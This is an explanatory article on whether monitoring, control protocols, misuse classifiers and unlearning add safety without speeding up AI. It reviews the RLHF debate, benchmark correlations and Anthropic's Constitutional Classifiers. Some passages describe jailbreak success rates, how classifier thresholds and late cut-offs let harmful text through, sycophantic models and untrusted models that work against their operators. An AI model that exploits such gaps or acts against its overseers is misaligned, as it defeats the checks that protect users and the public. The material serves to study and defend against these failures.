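# Monitoring, control, misuse filters and unlearning: do they add safety without speeding up AI?

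## What a capabilities externality is, and the dispute over RLHF

A capabilities externality is a side effect of AI safety work that makes AI more capable, more useful or faster to advance. Economists use the word "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Here, work meant to make a model safer also gives the companies that build and sell AI a better product. Many people who work on AI safety regard this as a possible harm, because they expect more capable systems to bring new dangers and want more time to prepare.

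The standard example of a capabilities externality is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who were worried about the long-term risks of AI did much of the early work on RLHF, and it then helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

Four other kinds of safeguard look less likely to repeat that history. A misuse classifier is a separate model that detects and blocks requests or answers likely to help someone do serious harm. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. Monitoring uses a second system to review an AI's actions or reasoning and flag or block what looks dangerous. A control protocol is a set of rules for using an untrusted model, meaning one that nobody has shown to be safe, so that harm stays limited even if the model works against its operators.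 None of these is meant to give users better answers. Whether they add safety without speeding up AI depends on what counts as speeding it up, a question researchers have debated in most detail over RLHF.

### Safety and ability on separate axes

The definition comes mostly from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to judge whether their work lowers the risk of a permanent catastrophe. By "general capabilities" they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They imagine a graph with general capabilities on one axis and some measure of safety on the other. A researcher who starts with model A could improve it into model B, which scores higher on safety but is no more capable, or model C, which scores higher on both. The capabilities externality is model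 C's gain in general capabilities over model A.

Model C may still be the safer one. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it acts destructively or someone misuses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude only that model C's effect on overall safety is harder to judge than model B's. The move from A to B is the clearest case of differential safety progress, an improvement in safety that is large relative to any improvement in general ability.

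Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything the system has seen. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also tend to detect anomalies better. Someone who just builds a more accurate classifier will therefore report a safety gain that the field would have got anyway. Some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much, and on this view only those make a model safer than it would have been by default.

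A safety tax is the extra computation, delay, lost ability or refused legitimate requests that a safeguard causes. A safeguard may go wrong by making AI more attractive than before or by making it so much worse that companies leave the safeguard out. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that companies can get very large safety benefits from measures with a very small safety tax, and that these are the measures other companies will copy. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise count reducing the drawbacks of safety features as a contribution in its own right, since the people who design future systems will weigh those drawbacks against the benefits.

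### How RLHF came to shape ChatGPT

A language model that has only been trained to continue text may well answer a question with more questions. RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. The predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a large gap means near certainty. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers earn higher scores. Because the reward model does the scoring in place of human raters, a modest number of human judgements can guide a large amount of training.

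Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for that. Christiano expected the simple version to fail eventually, since people cannot always tell whether an action is good, but he wanted it working so that he and others could study the failures and build something better. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team after Irving left and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

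RLHF moved into products quickly. According to the chronology in KubeDojo's *The Alignment Problem*, OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, on its developer site in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default model for paying developers on 27 January 2022. Soon afterwards, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted that even people interested only in capabilities had reason to care about the model, because a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed as well as one with 175 billion.

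A second line of work led to ChatGPT through WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls that John Schulman presented WebGPT as a safety project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and that several safety-minded researchers joined him for that reason. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, its question-and-answer format and its RLHF training, but left out the browsing, which was unreliable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about two months, UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, and van der Merwe and Stafforini reported a new $10 billion investment in OpenAI by Microsoft in *#7* of their newsletter *Future Matters*.

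### Christiano's defence and Habryka's replies

Early in 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He accepted that it made AI more useful and profitable, but thought the effect was small. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies had other makeshift fixes for the obvious problems. He also argued that safety researchers were few, were not trying to speed anything up, and worked in a field where each additional person contributes less. The more commercially valuable RLHF became, he thought, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI in those years, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

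Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. In his account RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT alone, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, was worth about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of that to RLHF. (This figure is his estimate of an effect across the whole industry; Microsoft's investment in OpenAI happens to be the same size.)

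Christiano disagreed about the cause. He had seen head-to-head comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse and made it easy for anyone to use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He believed people would have noticed anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 was released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly supported this view in January 2023. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls that the model had been available to developers for about ten months before OpenAI built ChatGPT, and that he had expected one of them to build such a product. His remark is weaker evidence about RLHF itself, because InstructGPT had become the developers' default at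 about the same time, and the model they overlooked may already have benefited from human feedback.

The first piece of evidence on the other side was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which made hostile and erratic remarks to users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Another commenter objected that Sydney's training seemed poor in general, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The second piece of evidence was the InstructGPT result, in which raters preferred the small model to one more than a hundred times its size. *What just happened?* takes the larger model to have had supervised fine-tuning, and if so, the result would count directly against Christiano's claim that imitation does nearly as well. If the larger model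 was plain GPT-3, the result shows that training on human preferences and examples helps a great deal, but not which of the two was responsible.

Habryka and Christiano came closer on the size of the effect than their opening statements suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. He supposed that this total varied by about half from year to year and that products accounted for half of the variation, so $50 billion to $125 billion would be due to products. His $10 billion was then 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was "probably happy to agree" with an increase of 2–5% in the yearly total, and he reckoned that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work)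 would arrive 1–4 weeks later.

Habryka's own figure was 8–16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the new money by three to five because he thought it would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had completely changed the race between companies, and he worried that regulation would be harder to achieve with Microsoft and Google both committed. Both men's estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Since Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, his estimate for RLHF comes to at least 4–8 weeks, while Christiano's must be some small part of 1–4. Neither man could observe a world without ChatGPT, and another commenter thought Habryka's investment totals were several times too high. The estimates are best read as a record of how much two informed people disagreed. Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little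 commercially has held up less well than his claim that others would have built it.

That second claim also has a weakness. Christiano said Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if colleagues had told him that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use. The only other laboratory Habryka could name with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. *What just happened?* argues that the likely "someone else" was usually another researcher who cared about safety and was excusing the work in the same way. If so, the argument describes a failure to coordinate, and each researcher who relies on it helps make it true.

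Christiano also argued that delay has drawbacks. If researchers avoid RLHF, people will underestimate what existing models can do, and progress will be faster and more abrupt once they discover this unused ability, which specialists call an overhang. In a later exchange, he gave a hypothetical example in which making AI look one year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because other inputs such as computing hardware advance at their own pace. Half of the lost year is then regained later, when the systems are closer to being dangerous and safety researchers can learn more from them. If time at that stage is twice as valuable as time now, the two effects cancel out. Christiano thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance, though less so than it appeared.

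The illustration holds only if something else does limit progress later. *What just happened?* objects that people who reason this way keep finding reasons to speed up one input after another, each time trusting a remaining input to limit progress. Hardware was the usual candidate, but it has since attracted heavy investment. AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. An advance that attracts that much capital relaxes the limit that was supposed to make it harmless.

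The defence's argument about safety itself is harder to dismiss. Like RLHF, several more ambitious proposals need a reward learned from costly human judgement, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Researchers also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. Christiano did not claim that all work on RLHF was good for safety, and he asked that each project show which important failure it would help to fix. *What just happened?* replies that, in practice, OpenAI's RLHF papers differed little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done.

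### The advice to avoid capabilities externalities

Five months before ChatGPT appeared, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave training on user preferences as an example of safety work with predictable capabilities externalities. They argued that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them at summarising, answering questions and writing code tends to make it more intelligent in general. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two because accuracy is a capability.

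Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how much a method improves a particular safety goal, and then how it affects scores that track general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy. A good method improves the ratio of safety to capabilities. They advise more cautious researchers to choose work that adds almost nothing to general ability. Some safety problems may only be possible to study in more advanced systems, but Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Christiano makes a similar argument, that others would have done it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika use theirs to reach the opposite conclusion, that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities themselves.

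Altman rejected the distinction between capabilities research and alignment research, which is work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. He called them "almost the same thing", because progress in one had brought progress in the other. Christiano commented that this was incoherent as an argument for going faster. He wrote that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so what matters is how safe a system is by the time it is capable enough to be dangerous. But he thought it would be equally wrong to avoid safety work on the grounds that it improves capabilities, because that would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

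A commenter who defended Hendrycks and Mazeika's position replied that much safety research has no such side effect. The examples were anomaly detection, the search for hidden behaviours planted in a model, and most work on robustness, which here means resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. The commenter also argued that researchers face strong pressure to make models better and are good at persuading themselves that an advance will help safety, so a rule of adding as little capability as possible may serve them better than judging each case separately. The commenter cited InstructGPT as a warning, saying that this safety team's project had led to ChatGPT arriving sooner and drawn billions of dollars into the AI race.

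Christiano proposed to value a project as its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of AI, where X is the harm done by a unit of acceleration. A project that yields one unit of safety and no acceleration is then worth 1, and a project that yields ten units of safety and one of acceleration is worth 10 − X. The second is better whenever X is below 9, even though its ratio of safety to capabilities is worse. He doubted that X times the acceleration was large in practice. He expected that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, and that a further tenth working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, given crowding and the importance of computing power. A commenter in a related discussion put the harm from side effects at roughly 1% of the value of the safety work. The commenter added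 that ruling out 30% of safety topics would reduce output by far more than 30%, because researchers crowded into the remaining topics would see diminishing returns and get in one another's way.

These figures are rough guesses too, and an average over the whole field is weak evidence about a single technique that meets commercial demand, as RLHF did. The more lasting disagreement is over what to count as capabilities. Christiano pointed out that unreliability is a major obstacle to selling AI, so any research that makes it more robust or honest in practice also makes it more valuable. His opponent agreed that safety sells but kept the term "general capabilities" for broad abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. Robustness research need not improve these abilities. Training a model to resist deceptive images, for instance, lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. The test that Hendrycks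 and Mazeika propose measures changes in what a model can do, not in what the product is worth, so a technique can pass it and still make its owner a good deal of money.

### What escaping the RLHF pattern would require

RLHF's commercial value came from changing how the model answered every request. To avoid speeding up AI in the same way, a safeguard would have to measurably reduce a serious danger while leaving the model's ability and the product's value nearly unchanged. Tests on the protected model alone cannot show whether a safeguard speeds up AI, because safety work can also do so by helping to train later models or by making a release acceptable that would otherwise not have happened. If Christiano's way of counting is right, the acceleration need not be zero, but it has to be small compared with the protection. The safety tax must also be low, or companies will leave the safeguard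 out. These requirements are in tension, because a safeguard that adds nothing to the product gives customers no reason to pay for it.

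## How safety work can speed up AI, and how to measure it

Safety work can speed up AI in at least four ways. They need separate names because a technique can have a large effect of one kind and no effect of another.

An ability effect is the change a technique makes in what the model itself can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before being trained for a particular task. Pretraining makes models more robust and easier to monitor, but also more accurate. The ability effect can also be negative, as when training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it worse at reasoning.

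A product effect is the change a technique makes in what the product is worth to its users. Suppose a company sells a homework helper to schools and adds a filter that blocks obscene answers. The filter doesn't change what the model can do, but more schools will buy the product. If the filter also blocks ordinary biology homework, the product may end up worth less.

A training effect is the gain in ability when companies use a safety tool's assessments to train models. Something like this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully check. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving a model feedback on its reasoning process and raising its scores in mathematics. A tool that finds mistakes in a proof can protect people who rely on the proof, but companies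 can also use it to train the next model to make fewer mistakes.

A permission effect is the extra release or use of a model that happens only because a safeguard makes it acceptable. If a company holds a model back because it might help someone make a pathogen, then releases it once a filter blocks such requests, the whole release is a permission effect.

### When more safety leads to more risk-taking

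The permission effect is a case of what economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to a laboratory that decides how capable a system to release. Outsiders first do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses a level of capability C. The chance that the system causes no catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The laboratory's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe.

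The laboratory therefore maximises e^(−C/S) × (C + k), and its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k. If k is zero, the laboratory matches any increase in S with an equal increase in C, so the chance of survival stays at 1/e, or about 37%. If k is 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from about 61% to 47%. The extra safety work then does net harm, although it would have helped if the laboratory had kept C at 1.

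The model behind these results is deliberately simple and assumes that the laboratory holds back because it fears an accident. One commenter doubted that the world was showing such "meaningful restraint". A company already going as fast as it can won't speed up when its system becomes safer. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change once AI offered both enormous benefits and enormous risks. *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance*, which introduces a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, also predicts less compensation when companies already operate near the limit of what they can build.

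*legible vs illegible ai safety problems* argues that work on problems that leaders and policymakers readily understand can have low or even negative value, because solving them leads companies to deploy very advanced AI sooner and leaves less time for the problems that leaders overlook. The argument counts against some of the most obviously useful safety work, but it is only as strong as the assumption that leaders would really wait for a solution before deploying.

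A misuse classifier can have no ability effect and still have a large permission effect. It is a separate model, so adding it doesn't change the main model's parameters. But if the company would not have released the main model without the classifier, then the model has customers only because of the classifier, and income from those customers can pay for a more capable successor. Tests of the model's abilities can't detect this effect, because it comes from the company's decision to release the model.

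### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren and colleagues made the best-known attempt to use data to separate safety from capability. They were concerned about "safetywashing", their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property), a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. Researchers had argued at length about which areas of safety had this problem, and Ren and colleagues thought it was better to measure it.

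Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading, common sense and reasoning. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were among the stronger open models of early 2024. The scores form the benchmark matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more because its scores were more spread out.

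They then reduced the 12 scores to one by principal component analysis. This method finds the set of weights, one for each test, that makes the weighted sums of the models' scores differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give larger differences.) These weights are the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its weighted sum:

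capabilities score of model i = B(i,1) × w(1) + B(i,2) × w(2) + … + B(i,12) × w(12)

Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the half-billion-parameter model scored −7.56. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models across the 12 tests. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, the score accounted for 78.3%.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no two models tie, the formula is

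ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 100%, exactly opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give something near zero. Before ranking, they turned every safety benchmark round where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

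| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A language model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers to another model's | 62.1% |
| Three tests of jailbreak resistance | The model withstands attempts to get round its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
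| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology, chemistry, cybersecurity) | The model lacks knowledge useful for weapons or attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward answers that people like, which is also what RLHF trains for. Their high correlations with general ability support Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument that pleasing users and making a model smarter largely coincide. The study also found a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. More capable models scored better on ETHICS but worse on MACHIAVELLI (a correlation of −49.9%), a set of text adventure games in which a player can gain by harming others.

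The correlations can help researchers choose topics. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, the problem may shrink without help from safety researchers, who can then work on problems that scale will not fix. The negative correlations are less precise than they look. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 39% in either direction about one time in twenty, and two of the three jailbreak results are weaker than that. It is safer to conclude that jailbreak resistance did not rise with general ability than that ability made resistance worse.

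### What later studies changed

The models in Ren and colleagues' study are now old, and there are many more benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for their main analysis. They found that capability benchmarks meant to measure the same thing mostly ranked models in a similar way, but safety benchmarks often did not. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analysed models released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that Ren and colleagues' general conclusion applies to only one generation of models.

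The two studies seem to disagree on bias, since Ren and colleagues found mostly low correlations. Much of the difference may come from which version of a test each group used. Some questions in BBQ, a common bias benchmark, cannot be answered from the text, and a model does well on them by saying so. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −37.3% for these ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the version whose text contains the answer. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's overall accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test, although it is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

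They found that models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. This matters especially for misuse filters, because a higher refusal score on its own may mean that a model has become better at recognising danger, or only that it has become more cautious about everything.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that those scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some of the correlation between a safety test and an ability test may therefore come from the scoring method.

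Other recent results also show that safety and ability can differ widely. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to act unsafely as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Safe behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the "Safetywashing" researchers worked, now ranks models separately for capability and risk. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability rankings when it was new but ninth on the risk index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, averaged second place on capability and had the lowest risk of all. Because the two models were nearly equal in ability, something other than general ability must account for the large difference in their safety.

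*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also supports the idea of a single capabilities score, finding that one number per model predicts most benchmark results well. However, it cites an analysis by Burnham, who found a second component in nearly the same data that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A safeguard could damage one of these skills and barely change the overall score, so anyone measuring how much a safeguard reduces capabilities should look at several abilities separately.

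### Why a correlation across models is not the effect of a safeguard

Ren and colleagues compared different models, which varied in size, training data, developer and much else. A safeguard's effect on ability is the change it causes in a single model when nothing else changes. Suppose every company put a good misuse classifier on its most capable model and none on its weaker ones. Safety and ability would then have a strong positive correlation across models, even though the classifiers didn't make any model more capable.

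*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the hundred combinations of model and language, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. The researchers then removed the average of each model and each language, to see whether a model was harder to attack in the languages where its general knowledge was unusually good. The correlation shrank to −0.03, so almost all of the apparent link came from differences between models and between languages.

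The same caution applies to the most negative correlations in the "Safetywashing" study, which are for hazardous knowledge. WMDP asks questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker, and a model counts as safer when it gets more of them wrong. The correlation with capability, about −81% to −88%, therefore means that more capable models tend to know more dangerous things. Danger also grew with ability in later monitoring. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that within a year the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks and by 38% for biology. Neither result measures what else a model loses when the dangerous knowledge is removed. Removal could leave everything else intact or also erase much of ordinary biology, and the correlation across models would be the same.

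Ren and colleagues give no figure for monitoring because they covered only areas with well-established benchmarks. The closest later evidence is in *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). In R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and judges which are unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records they catch and the share of harmless ones they clear, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. More knowledgeable models were thus better at catching unsafe records but hardly better at avoiding false positives, the harmless actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

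This result shows that capable models tend to make better monitors, but not that monitoring makes the monitored model more capable, which an ability effect would require. A company that puts a strong monitor over an agent is using ability that already existed.

Wang and colleagues also show that such studies can easily mislead. R-Judge's usual score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. In an early sample of seven models, those that cleared more harmless records also seemed much more likely to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 in that sample, but 0.02 with 18 models.

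### Comparing one model with and without the safeguard

A better test measures the same model before and after adding the safeguard. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended this comparison between models A, B and C, and published examples show that it can reveal effects that a survey of different models would miss. *Safety Tax* (2025) started with models that had become less safe after reasoning training. Further training on refusals restored much of their safety, but cut reasoning accuracy by 15.16 percentage points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 points in a model called LIMO.

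*SAVeR²* (2026) puts the comparison into a formula. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

The safety tax on reasoning is the size of Δ when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. A positive Δ matters just as much for judging whether safety work speeds up AI, because it is the effect on ability that worried people about RLHF. The formula measures only the reasoning part of the safety tax.

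*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, advises developers to measure the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use. A filter that wrongly blocks one exam question in a thousand may seem almost harmless but may still be a serious nuisance to a laboratory whose staff ask about viruses all day.

Suppose a company limits a model to 10,000 approved testers because the model gives useful answers to 40% of dangerous test requests. The company plans to release it more widely once that share is below 5%. It tries two safeguards separately, a misuse classifier and more training on people's preferences. The numbers here are invented.

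| Measure | No new safeguard | Misuse classifier | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get a useful answer | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Ability tests, model on its own | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Computing cost per request | 100 | 104 | 100 |
| People who can use the model | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Preference training halves the share of dangerous requests that succeed, to 20%, and raises the ability score by five points. It has no permission effect, because 20% is still above the company's limit. The classifier prevents nine-tenths of the harmful answers and has no ability effect. Its safety tax is 4% more computation and one extra refusal for every 200 harmless requests. But it also lets 990,000 more people use the model, and whether total danger falls depends on how many of them have bad intentions. Judged by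 ability alone, only preference training seems to speed up AI, but the last row of the table leads to a very different conclusion.

The company would still need to separate the classifier's product effect from its permission effect. It could give the classifier to a randomly chosen half of the approved testers, then compare how much the two halves used the model and what they would pay for it. Both halves would have access to the model, so any difference would be a product effect. To find a training effect, the company would have to train two copies of a later model with the same data and computing power, use the classifier's verdicts as a reward signal for only one, and compare their abilities.

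When a technique alters the model, small effects on its ability are hard to detect, so a report of "no loss of ability" means little without a margin of error. If a model gets 71% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.4 points. Two versions that answered separate sets of questions would have to differ by about 4 points before the company could reasonably rule out luck. The comparison is much more precise if both versions answer the same questions. If 20 answers then change from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference is √40/1,000, or about 0.6 points, and the company can rule out a change of more than about 1.2 points.

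Ren and colleagues anticipated an objection to this kind of comparison, that researchers could agree to hold the model constant when they test a safety method. They replied that such norms have been weak in the past. Early work on robustness to blurred or damaged images used scores that adjusted for ability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude ability by design. Their example is the calibration of a model's confidence, which is commonly measured with the Brier score. This score equals the calibration error plus a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Researchers can use it to compare two calibration methods fairly on one model, but across different models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was 20.1%.

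Their concern is about many laboratories competing on a public score when they can win by training a bigger model. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks. But for somebody deciding whether to add a particular safeguard to a particular model, the calibration example supports comparing the model with and without the safeguard, since even a flawed score was informative when the model stayed the same.

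The larger difficulty is that usually only the company has access to both versions of a model. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely tested both versions for danger. Of the models they discuss in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), OpenAI's o1 had the fullest published results for both versions. Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests of R1.

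Bowen and colleagues could not obtain the unprotected models either, so instead of testing dangerous knowledge directly, they asked chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. These results show that o1 knew a good deal of chemistry and usually refused to misuse it. Only OpenAI had the information needed to tell how much o1's safeguards had reduced its abilities, or whether the company would have released it without them.

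## Misuse classifiers: how they work and what they cost

A company can turn off a misuse classifier without changing the main model, so the classifier's effect is unusually easy to test. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, for a method it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers described one version in 2025 and another that needs much less compute in 2026. Both protect Claude models against jailbreaks, mainly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

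### From written rules to a blocked answer

The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published one for chemical weapons. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking, and forbids help with buying or producing restricted chemicals.

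A language model with no training in refusal then writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove any refusals, translate and reword the remaining examples, put some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless material from contractors. They train the classifiers on this collection, so nobody has to gather real requests for weapons. To cover a different danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

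Including examples from the list of harmless topics improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. The researchers set a limit on false positives in advance, and a classifier that cannot recognise ordinary chemistry as harmless can stay within that limit only by flagging less of everything, including attacks.

When someone asks Claude how to purify a chemical, an input classifier in the 2025 system scores how likely the whole request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise Claude starts to answer, and after every token (a word or part of a word) an output classifier updates a score for how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as this score passes the threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so a block can come too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful content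 appeared before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives for several public collections of requests, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A company can also choose stricter filters, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity on its later model Claude Fable 5.

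### What the 2025 figures measure

Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the best-known result: classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The test used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers included many of the most effective attacks then known and discarded any prompt that failed on a model without refusal training. The 86% is therefore how often selected, strong attacks got past Claude's ordinary refusals, and a plain dangerous question would succeed much less often.

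Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways. The protected system stopped 95.6% of all attempts, and it stopped 94.9% of the attempts that would have got past Claude's own refusals (1 − 4.4/86). The second figure is the better measure of what the classifiers added. In a separate test on prompts from human attackers, Claude's refusal training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

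The 23.7% increase in computation is measured in price. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 real exchanges, counted the tokens that Claude and the classifiers would process, and multiplied them by what Anthropic charges customers for models of each size. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Input therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers had to process, so any large saving had to come from the input.

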